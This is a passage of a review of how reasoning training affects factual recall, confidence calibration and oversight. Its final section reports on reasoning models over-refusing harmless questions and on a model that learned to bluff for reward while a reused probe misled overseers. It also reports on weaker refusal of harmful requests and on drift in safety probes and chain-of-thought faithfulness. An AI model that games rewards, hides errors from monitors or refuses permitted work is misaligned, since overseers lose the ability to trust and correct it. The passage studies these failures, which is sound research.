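In one experiment, GRPO and three epochs of SFT produced similar gains on MATH-500. The SFT model scored 14 points lower than the GRPO model on instruction following but only one point lower on MMLU, so the choice of training method mattered much more for instruction following than for knowledge. GRPO itself lowered the MMLU score by three points, which is most of the drop SFT caused.

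Rajani and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. GRPO was unstable at high learning rates and SFT was ineffective at low ones, so they used a learning rate about 50 times higher for SFT. OLMo had already been through some RLVR. They didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance.

The researchers suspected that SFT had overwritten facts in the middle layers, where earlier research located much of a model's factual memory. SFT changed the weights roughly 40 to 50 times as much as GRPO did, and it changed the middle layers more than the early ones. But when they repeated SFT with the suspected parts frozen, the MMLU score was 57%, no better than before. Freezing those parts should have prevented the loss if overwriting them had caused it, so the loss must have come from changes elsewhere. Those changes may have made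 facts in the frozen parts harder to use.

### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve abilities it doesn't train. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning problems with images, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model improved on seven of nine tests, but its score on LISA, a test of picking out part of an image, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Released reasoning models did even worse on some tests. One, Vision-R1-7B, scored zero on a set of questions about diagrams, which again looks like a failure to answer in the right format.

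In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment on Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, using problems from Huan and colleagues. After reinforcement learning on identical data, both models improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. SFT did broader damage to both models, and more to Gemma. The SFT traces came from a larger Qwen model, so they were less similar to Gemma's own outputs than to Qwen3-14B's.

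Their theory separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. Suppose a model tackles a question with algebra half of the time, by trial and error 30% of the time, and by recalling the answer directly 20% of the time. The training problems reward algebra and trial and error, and the teacher for SFT uses only algebra. If the new question resembles the training problems, then after enough reinforcement learning the model drops direct recall and keeps the other two strategies in their old proportions:

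$$\text{algebra: } \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.3} = 62.5\% \qquad \text{trial and error: } \frac{0.3}{0.5+0.3} = 37.5\%$$

After SFT, the model can use only algebra, so it never solves a question that requires trial and error, whereas the other model sometimes does. Neither model can answer a question that requires direct recall.

This theory gives a reason to expect less forgetting from reinforcement learning, but does not guarantee that factual recall is safe. Remembering the answer rarely solves a mathematics problem, so if a model treats a trivia question like a mathematics problem, RLVR could suppress the recall that the question requires. That might be part of what happened to MiMo-7B and DeepMath-Zero. However, the theory depends on strong simplifying assumptions, and Cheng and colleagues tested it on reasoning strategies, not on recall of facts. They found that Qwen used an average of 2.66 strategies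 per question after training, down from 3.24.

### Penalties and replay

The usual penalty is proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. Phan and colleagues point out that developers compute it only on the current training problems, so it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps other knowledge. Suppose training barely changes a model's answers to mathematics problems but changes its answer to the question of who designed Brannsted's clock tower. The chance that it answers Varnholt falls from 80% to 20%, and the chance that it answers Lindqvist rises from 20% to 80%. The divergence on that question is about 0.83, but the penalty doesn't include it if the question isn't in the training set.

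The penalty may still help, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. Limiting the change on mathematics may therefore limit it elsewhere, as the results of Shenfeld and colleagues suggest. But the two changes are only weakly related, and Chen and colleagues usually found that removing the penalty did not increase forgetting.

Phan and colleagues propose replay, which means mixing general training data back in with the reasoning problems. Their version, RECAP, also adjusts how much each training objective counts. For each objective *k*, it computes $c_k$, the average recent loss divided into the average loss just before it, and $i_k$, a measure of how much the loss is fluctuating. With *K* objectives, the weight is

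$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}}$$

An objective gets more weight if its loss is still falling or is unstable. The answer format, for example, is easy to learn, so it soon gets less weight than correctness.

RECAP raised the LISA score to 67.2, above the original model's. On MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning, it scored 34.2, compared with 33.9 for training on reasoning alone. Replay with equal weights kept the LISA score at 65.2 but reached only 31.9 on MMMU-Pro. It isn't clear that the weighting caused this difference, because the researchers set *T* to 5, which keeps the weights close together. For example, if two objectives have both levelled off, but one is steady ($i$ = 0) and the other fluctuates ($i$ = 0.3), their weights are 0.97 and 1.03.

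Replay is harder to apply to rare facts, because a developer can include examples of every important skill but not every obscure fact from pretraining. In experiments by Palit and colleagues, replay did more to prevent the sudden collapse than to prevent the slow erosion. Replaying some trivia might therefore keep a model answering trivia questions while it continued to lose facts that weren't in the sample.

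### When the training text contains the facts

Neither supervised fine-tuning (SFT) nor reinforcement learning necessarily makes a model's knowledge worse. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) studied Qwen models trained with SFT, reinforcement learning or both on medical and mathematical problems. Some of the models had already been distilled from R1. The paper split each reasoning trace into the facts the model used and the steps it took, and scored the two separately.

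SFT raised accuracy in both subjects and was especially important in medicine, where the models needed facts they could learn from the training text. It also made the reasoning less efficient, with each step contributing 38.9% less towards the answer on average. Reinforcement learning improved the medical knowledge in the traces by making the models stop using inaccurate or irrelevant facts.

This measures whether the facts a model writes are correct, not how many it can recall, so a model could score better by mentioning fewer facts. Because the training was about medicine, the study also doesn't show what happens to medical knowledge when a model trains on mathematics. It does suggest a trade-off that comparisons of forgetting leave out, since SFT can add new facts to a model and RLVR mostly can't.

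### A run that would settle it

To find out whether the training method affects factual knowledge, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, each with a different method, and test them on open factual questions before and after. OLMo would be a good choice because its training data is public, so researchers could sort the questions by how often each fact appears in it.

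One version would be trained with GRPO, one with SFT on a stronger model's solutions, and one with SFT on its own correct attempts, with new attempts collected for each pass. The researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each method and then compare versions whose mathematics scores have risen equally, say by 10 points. Otherwise a method could seem safe only because it had taught the model less. They should also measure the KL divergence on both factual questions and mathematics problems.

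If the damage to factual recall comes from imitating outside text, the version trained on a stronger model's solutions should lose the most, and the other two should lose about equally little. If all three lose the same amount, the cause is more likely to be training on little besides mathematics, and changing the training method won't help. Rajani and colleagues came closest to this design, and the one-point difference they found on MMLU is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test of mostly well-known material, so it could have missed a loss of recall.

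## Whether confidence still tracks accuracy after reasoning training

Reasoning training can make a model's confidence a worse guide to which answers are right, even when its recall of facts is unchanged. Ordinary RLVR tends to make models more overconfident, especially on questions unlike the training problems. Adding a reward for confidence that matches accuracy corrects much of the problem in mathematics, but less of it for obscure facts.

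### Three ways to read confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing methods of estimating a model's confidence into three groups. Suppose a model answers that Ilse Varnholt designed Brannsted's clock tower. A user can ask the model how sure it is, and it may state 95%. The user can also ask the original question ten times, and if six of the answers name Varnholt, that suggests a confidence of 60%. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can instead look up how likely it was to write "Varnholt".

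The three readings can disagree. Once a model has settled on Varnholt in its chain of thought, it assigns her name a probability near 100% in the answer, even if another attempt would have ended with a different name. The token probability then mostly shows that the answer follows from the reasoning. The model generates the stated number as text, so it may not match either of the others.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary RLVR, then compared how well its stated confidence and its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the subject the model had trained on, its stated confidence scored 0.50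 and its token probabilities scored 0.72.

The probabilities a model assigns to possible confidence scores can hold more information than the score it states. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) took a model trained with RLVR on mathematics and averaged all the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86.

A model's stated confidence can also be inconsistent across attempts at the same question. A model might name Varnholt with 80% confidence in one attempt and Karl Lindqvist with 70% in the next, for a total of 150%, although only one of them can have designed the tower. Damani and colleagues found that the total confidence across conflicting answers often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tests.

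### Why a reward for right answers leaves confidence untrained

RLVR's usual reward is 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether the model's stated confidence is 60% or 99%. Training therefore never corrects this confidence, which can drift as the weights change for other reasons. Damani and colleagues prompted their RLVR model for its confidence only after training.

Token probabilities tend to rise, because training makes successful responses more likely. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, its average confidence measured this way rose from about 88% to over 98%. The reward does not make this rise inevitable. The researchers offer a proof that the best possible model under such a reward always gives the same response to a given question, but a model that divides its attempts among several correct responses earns the same reward.

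### The Brier score

To train a model to report its confidence accurately, developers need a penalty that is smallest on average when the stated confidence equals the model's chance of being right. The usual choice is the Brier score, $(q-a)^2$, where *q* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the answer has a chance *p* of being right. The penalty is then $(1-q)^2$ with probability *p* and $q^2$ otherwise, so its expected value is

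$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the number the model states. The term before it is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model minimises its expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and about 0.36 for stating 95%.

On its own, this penalty has a loophole. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and pay nothing. Damani and colleagues therefore combine it with the ordinary reward for a right answer, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

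$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

If a model's stated confidence equals its probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right and zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

Other penalties that encourage honest confidence can fail this test. The logarithmic penalty, for example, is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right that honestly states 60% would score about 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. It would do better to answer wrongly on purpose and state 0%, which scores 0.

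RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right still receives an average reward of 0.01. But it does give the model a reason to report 10% confidence in that guess, which lets the user disregard it.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train the Qwen2.5-7B base model on HotpotQA and on mathematics. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The mathematics set had 15,000 training problems. They then tested each model on five or six other datasets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

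| Trained on | Method | Accuracy, same subject (%) | ECE, same subject | Accuracy, other tests (%) | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| | RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | No training | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| | RLVR | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

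After RLVR, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, which tests the subject it was trained on, fell from 0.53 to 0.37, apparently only because it got more answers right. Its stated confidence seems to have stayed near 100% on every test. A model that gives 100% confidence for every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the RLVR model's ECE matched its error rate both on HotpotQA (0.37 and 37%) and on the other tests (0.46 and 46%).

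RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point in either training subject and cut the ECE on other tests by about half. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge whether the RLVR model's answers were right. With this judge, the ECE nearly matched RLCR's within the training subject, at 0.07 on HotpotQA, but was higher on other tests. After training on mathematics, it was 0.33 on those tests, compared with 0.25 for RLCR.

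In one version of RLCR, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics. On other tests, calibration improved, with ECE falling to 0.18, but accuracy dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect catastrophic forgetting. That would fit the evidence that imitating another model's text disturbs old abilities, although these tests measure reasoning and reading as well as factual recall.

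### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that the accuracy and calibration parts of a combined reward such as RLCR's conflict when a model is overconfident. Suppose a model solves half of its problems carefully, stating 90% confidence and getting 70% right. It guesses at the other half, stating 60% confidence and getting 20% right. Its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 45%. Training can lower the average confidence by making the model guess more often, but this also lowers its accuracy. They prove that whenever an overconfident model is more often right when it is more confident, the update that reduces overconfidence points partly against the update that raises accuracy.

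The proof treats the confidence attached to each response as fixed. In the example, the model could also learn to state 70% confidence when it is careful and 20% when it guesses, without losing accuracy. The argument is also compatible with the result that RLCR's ideal model is both accurate and calibrated, because two goals can interfere with each other during training even if the same model would meet both.

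To avoid the interference, Ma and colleagues use a method called DCPO, which rewards the two parts of a response separately. The reward for a right answer affects only the reasoning and the answer, and the reward for calibration affects only the stated confidence. The target for that confidence is a weighted average of the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the success rate of all the attempts at the same problem. With equal weights and a success rate of 60%, the target is 0.8 for a right attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one.

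On five mathematics tests where every model stated its confidence, ordinary RLVR reached an accuracy of 57.4% with an ECE of 0.372, RLCR reached 56.5% with 0.139, and DCPO reached 60.8% with 0.128. The RLVR model scored 60.4% when the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities instead, so DCPO's gain in accuracy may be small. On a programming test, LiveCodeBench v5, RLVR scored 32.0%, RLCR 26.7%, and DCPO 31.4%.

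DCPO's calibration reward is flawed, though, because it penalises the absolute distance from the target, which an honest confidence estimate doesn't always minimise. A model that succeeds 60% of the time but can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones scores best by stating 80% confidence. With a squared penalty on the same targets, it would score best by stating 60%.

### Three methods from autumn 2026

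Researchers have since tried to improve on RLCR by changing different parts of the process. The table gives each team's results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with RLCR's score first. The teams used different tests, so only the changes from RLCR's score can be compared across teams, and only roughly.

| Method | What it changes | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | How the model expresses confidence | 68.2 → 75.3 | 0.167 → 0.094 |
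| RL-ARC | The reward | 66.0 → 66.1 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| CalibSFT | The model's confidence before reinforcement learning | 65.3 → 67.2 | 0.145 → 0.086 |

Fan and colleagues designed CREDO because models tend to state the same few numbers over and over, for right and wrong answers alike. CREDO adds two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes

$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high})+P(\text{low})}$$

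If the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, its confidence *c* is 0.75. Since *c* is a smooth function of the weights, training can adjust it directly with a squared penalty, whereas RLCR can improve confidence only when the model happens to write a better number. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts whose result differs sharply from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes.

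When Fan and colleagues kept only the half of the mathematics answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were correct with CREDO, compared with 95.2% with RLCR and 92.7% with ordinary RLVR. But they tested CREDO only on mathematics and code, and users can't read its confidence without access to the output probabilities.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state its confidence $r$ in its reasoning as well as its confidence $q$ in its answer. It subtracts an extra penalty from RLCR's reward, proportional to $(q-r)^2$ for a right answer and to $r^2$ for a wrong one. This makes the model more cautious, but reporting its confidence honestly no longer maximizes its expected reward. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 48% confidence in its answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come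 from a general lowering of stated confidence that happens to offset overconfidence.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) introduce CalibSFT in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* to address a problem that arises before reinforcement learning. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels a model states, so it can rarely reinforce low ones.

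CalibSFT therefore fine-tunes the model on its own responses before reinforcement learning, replacing the confidence stated in each response with a better estimate. It samples 50 responses to each question and calculates these target values in the same way as DCPO. It then selects equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model trains on the whole range. For wrong responses, it trains the model only on the stated confidence, not on the reasoning.

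The reruns of older methods in these three studies suggest that calibration training often lowers accuracy, but that this loss is avoidable. On mathematics, RLCR scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary RLVR in Wang and colleagues' runs and 2.4 points lower in Fan and colleagues'. In Lee and Lee's runs, it scored between 0.6 and 7.4 points lower, with the largest loss in the 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

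DCPO's advantage in calibration is less certain. Fan and colleagues found it worse calibrated than RLCR on mathematics, with an expected calibration error of 0.217 against 0.159, while Wang and colleagues found it slightly better calibrated.

### Mathematics and facts

Many of these results concern only mathematics and code, where a model can often check its work. It usually can't check a birthday that way. Wang and colleagues report factual tests separately, and their results show what happens to confidence about facts when Qwen3-8B trains further on mathematics. (It had already had reasoning training.)

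| Further training | Accuracy, mathematics (%) | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, TriviaQA (%) | ECE, TriviaQA | Accuracy, PopQA (%) | ECE, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 0.34 | 55.2 | 0.37 | 20.9 | 0.64 |
| RLVR | 64.2 | 0.32 | 55.0 | 0.41 | 21.4 | 0.72 |
| RLCR | 65.3 | 0.14 | 55.2 | 0.23 | 21.3 | 0.48 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2 | 0.09 | 55.3 | 0.11 | 21.2 | 0.32 |

In one short training run, RLVR left factual accuracy almost unchanged but made the model more overconfident about facts. This is one of the cleaner demonstrations that calibration can get worse while measured knowledge stays the same. The result doesn't rule out a loss of facts over a longer run.

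The model's confidence scores also still separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as before. Their AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.76 both before and after RLVR, and on PopQA it fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. RLVR mostly raised the scores for right and wrong answers alike, which is easier to correct than scores that no longer separate the two. RLCR then raised the AUROC to 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on PopQA, although all of its training problems were mathematical.

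PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, remained the hardest case. Even after CalibSFT and RLCR, the model got 21% of the questions right with an ECE of 0.32, which implies an average stated confidence of about 53%, more than twice its accuracy.

Lee and Lee also reported separate results for factual questions from SimpleQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but those for the older Qwen2.5-7B are less encouraging. After training on mathematics, the ECE was 0.56 with RLVR, 0.23 with RLCR and 0.19 with RL-ARC, but the AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.54 with either RLCR or RL-ARC. The model was less overconfident overall with these two methods, but its confidence still barely helped to identify wrong answers.

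### How thinking can improve calibration

The best evidence on the other side comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with instruct models on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the instruct model. The advantage also held on an unambiguous subset of Natural Questions, where several of the reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts, so higher accuracy can't explain it.

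The paper's main tables give identical figures for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on, to three decimal places on every test. One set must have been copied by mistake, so the difference between Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA with thinking on (0.063) and off (0.207) may not be real.

Other experiments in the study are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had to answer without a chain of thought, its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.150. When it was given its original reasoning with the alternatives and changes of direction edited out, its ECE was 0.161. Removing only the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised the ECE to just 0.063. So the calibration benefit seems to come from considering other answers to the question.

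In one example, the model's answer was Cleisthenes throughout, but its confidence rose when it wrote that he had also created the Council of 500, fell when it raised Pericles as a possible answer, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out. A model that answers immediately has no such evidence on which to base its confidence.

Instruct models can also become better calibrated by reasoning as they answer, without further training. When Yoon and colleagues prompted GLM-4-32B with three examples of this kind of reasoning, its expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, the same as that of GLM-Z1-32B, the reasoning model from the same family.

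These findings are compatible with RLVR harming calibration. Yoon and colleagues compared finished reasoning models with instruct models, which have their own post-training and tend to be overconfident, so they didn't measure how RLVR changes a model's confidence. The RLVR model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA wrote only 92 tokens per question on average, which leaves little room for considering alternatives.

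However, reasoning before answering doesn't always keep a model's confidence in line with its accuracy. Qwen3-8B reasoned first in Wang and colleagues' tests, but its TriviaQA results imply an average confidence of about 92%, while it was right 55% of the time. Yoon and colleagues found that forcing models to think for longer didn't reliably help, and Damani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues in which deeper reasoning could make models more overconfident.

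In one experiment, Damani and colleagues varied both the training reward and whether the model analysed its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The reward had the larger effect on calibration. Telling the RLVR model to do the analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis and 0.03 when it could include it.

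## What overseers could lose, and whether they would notice

Developers, auditors and companies that deploy a model may send its least confident answers to a human reviewer, count on it to refuse harmful requests, read its activations with a probe, or check its written reasoning for signs of trouble. Reasoning training could weaken any of these safeguards even if the model loses no factual knowledge. Researchers have tested all four to some extent, but few of the tests compare a model with the same model before reasoning training.

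### Stated doubt

Suppose a company has people review every answer in which its model has less than 80% confidence. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong, and the reviewers see 300 answers, including 150 of the errors. Reasoning training then makes the model more confident about everything. It still gets 200 answers wrong, but the reviewers now see only 60 answers, including 40 of the errors. The company misses 160 errors instead of 50, and the only outward sign is that fewer answers are sent for review.

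The calibration results make this plausible. Ordinary RLVR made Qwen3-8B more overconfident about facts, but its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. The company could therefore catch most of the errors by reviewing the 300 least confident answers instead of using a fixed cut-off. The calibration studies did not test a review process like this before and after training. Fan and colleagues came closest by keeping only the more confident half of a model's answers, but they tested mathematics and compared training methods with one another.

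A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, asked 15 open models about news from late 2025, after the models' training data ended. The instruct models declined 24.5% of these questions, models trained with GRPO declined 16.7%, and DeepSeek's distilled models declined 8.2%. The s1.1 models, which learned to reason by SFT, declined 77.4%. But they also declined 73.6% of questions about 2023, which their training data covered, so their refusals were almost useless for identifying questions beyond their knowledge.

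### Refusal of harmful requests

Kini and colleagues also found that distilled models refused harmful requests much less often than instruct models from the same families. But reasoning models refused harmless questions more often. When asked whether someone in an everyday story had acted wrongly, the instruct models refused 0.5% of the time, the GRPO models 16%, the distilled models 32% and the SFT models 83%. An overseer who tracked only the total number of refusals could miss both changes, because the extra refusals of harmless questions would offset the missing refusals of harmful requests.

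The drop in refusals of harmful requests comes from comparing distilled models with instruct models trained separately from the same base models, so it doesn't show that distillation removed a tendency to refuse. The distilled models may never have learned to refuse in the first place. A company that replaces an instruct model with a distilled one gets fewer refusals either way, but the distinction matters for working out what reasoning training destroys.

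The s1.1 models did start from instruct models, so their results are better evidence of change. They produced more than twice as much toxic text as the instruct models, even when the prompt forbade it. But the study tested harmful requests only on distilled models. It also compared all three kinds of training with the same average baseline, although the groups contained models of different sizes. Privacy improved, since the distilled models disclosed other people's private details less often than the instruct models did.

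Kini and colleagues suggest using the KL divergence between a reasoning model and its instruct counterpart as a warning sign. Their evidence for this is mixed. On prompts meant to draw out toxic text, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled and GRPO models had similar divergences (357 and 346), but average toxicity rose by less than 3 points with distillation and by almost 14 with GRPO. The toxicity averages include larger models, so the comparison is rough, but the divergence clearly can't replace a direct test of behaviour.

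Results from distilled models may not apply to other reasoning models either. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses depends largely on the opening sentence of its reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision develops more gradually. This may be because distillation teaches a model to imitate deliberation without fully teaching it to deliberate, much as it seems to teach models to write "wait" without reconsidering an answer.

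### Probes from an earlier checkpoint

Training a new probe for every release takes time and labelled examples, so auditors would like to reuse old probes. A reused probe works only if it still scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones and its cut-off still falls between the two groups. After post-training, the ranking usually holds, but the cut-off often no longer separates the groups.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied the probes unchanged to the models DeepSeek distilled from those base models. Distillation rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the main test changed by no more than 0.011.

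A turn of that size does less damage than it seems to. If the scores of the two groups form equal bell curves whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest case, turning the direction by an angle $\theta$ reduces *d* to $d\cos\theta$. A 30-degree turn leaves 87% of the separation and lowers an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The probes kept 88–98% of the separation available in the distilled models, probably because part of the turn was in directions that they ignore.

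The old cut-off did less well. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests when applied to the base models, and 38–68% when applied to the distilled ones. An overseer would probably notice so many extra false alarms. A shift in the other direction would be harder to notice, because the probe would stop raising alarms.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that kind of shift after reinforcement learning. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. Answering that it did follow always earned at least a payment *b*, even without a proof. Answering that it did not follow earned *r*, but only if the model correctly listed everything that did follow. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability *p* therefore earns *pr* on average,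 so it beats the bluff when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

With a success rate of 77%, the reward for the honest answer has to be at least 1.3 times the reward for the bluff. The model ended up bluffing on nearly every puzzle in many of the runs that started below this threshold, but in none that started above it.

Before training, the researchers had fitted a probe to detect whether a conclusion really followed. In ten models that had learned to bluff, the probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But all the scores for false conclusions had risen. For example, if false conclusions had scored around −3 and true ones around 3 before training, they might now score around 2 and 6. With the old cut-off of zero, the probe classed 55–98% of the false conclusions as true. An overseer who used it to check the model's answers would have found that the two mostly agreed and been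 falsely reassured.

Two smaller studies also suggest that the information a probe needs survives reinforcement learning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo model through 13 checkpoints of training on school mathematics. Probes for planted reasoning mistakes stayed at an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 throughout. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) trained separate probes on a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a GRPO-trained version of it to tell reasoning problems from factual questions. Both probes did this perfectly, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. By the formula above, a change that large could lower the AUROC of a probe trained before reinforcement learning from 0.90 to about 0.72. However, the task was very easy, since a classifier using only the words scored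 0.99.

Other kinds of post-training give mixed results. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that probes for true and false statements worked about as well on a Llama instruct model as on its base model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested four kinds of safety probe after ordinary fine-tuning, and their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases. Probes for private information failed most often. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any new labels, repaired all 111 failures that Duan tried to fix. Checking and realigning probes after reasoning training would therefore be an easy precaution.

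A working probe doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) rewarded a model for low harmfulness scores from a frozen copy of the original model. This mostly preserved the ability to monitor one model's activations, but with enough training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals.

None of these studies tested a truth probe on long-tail facts before and after reasoning training. Such a probe might also miss the errors that matter most. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. If a model strongly associates Karl Lindqvist with Brannsted, it may wrongly produce his name by the same process that produces correct answers, and the probe would not detect the error.

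### Agreement between the reasoning and the answer

Overseers who read a model's chain of thought assume it affects the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer. If the answer stays the same wherever the cut falls, the model had probably settled on it before writing the reasoning.

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from models that work with images. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that the share of responses whose reasoning was both correct and consistent with the answer often fell during reinforcement learning. Rewarding the models only when their reasoning and answer agreed helped keep the two consistent, but the models also learned shortcuts that satisfied the reward. *RFEval* (2026) found that such training can weaken the link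 between reasoning and answer, and that a model's accuracy doesn't show whether this has happened.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which removed individual steps from models' reasoning, provides evidence on the other side. On five of six tasks, removing a step changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74–88% of the time, and a single step alone was almost never enough to reach the same answer. DeepSeek-R1 also depended on its reasoning, while several other frontier models mostly didn't. But these models come from different companies, so comparing them can't show what reinforcement learning did to any of them. The studies also measure different things, since a model can depend on every step of its reasoning and still misstate the conclusion.

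Standard reinforcement learning doesn't seem to make reasoning steps more reliable. In *FaithRL* (2026), the share of steps supported by evidence hardly changed under GRPO, but rose from 51.4% to 82.5% when the researchers trained for it directly.

For factual questions, a model's reasoning may tell an overseer little, even if training leaves that reasoning unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, wrote only a plan for a search before recalling an award date. Its reasoning gave a reader no way to check the date, though it did not contradict it.

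### Whether anyone would notice

Overseers outside a company depend largely on the results it publishes, which seldom compare a model with its own earlier checkpoints. Kini and colleagues surveyed the reports for eight models or groups of models. Five reports covered safety, but none covered the category that includes questions about events after the training data ended. Their categories don't include closed-book accuracy, which some developers publish. OpenAI reported it for o3, for example, but compared o3 only with other reasoning models.

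Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores don't show whether reasoning training helped or hurt factual recall, because the two releases may differ in size, pretraining and much else.

DeepSeek is a partial exception, because it published SimpleQA scores for several stages of R1's training. But these are only averages, and an average can rise while a model loses many facts.

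Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 questions, most of them about well-known facts, before and after reasoning training:

| Facts | Questions | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,000 | 8,100 | 270 | 450 | 8,280 |
| Rare | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,500 | 470 | 500 | 8,530 |

The developer can truthfully report that accuracy rose from 85.0% to 85.3%, even though the model now gets wrong half of the rare questions it used to answer correctly. If a question about Varnholt's clock tower is one of those it now gets wrong, nobody is likely to notice until someone who already knows the answer asks it.

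A developer has the checkpoints from before and after reasoning training, so it could easily count the answers lost and gained, separately for common and rare facts, and publish the results. Outsiders can do this only for open models whose starting checkpoints are also public.

### Whether search makes stored facts unimportant

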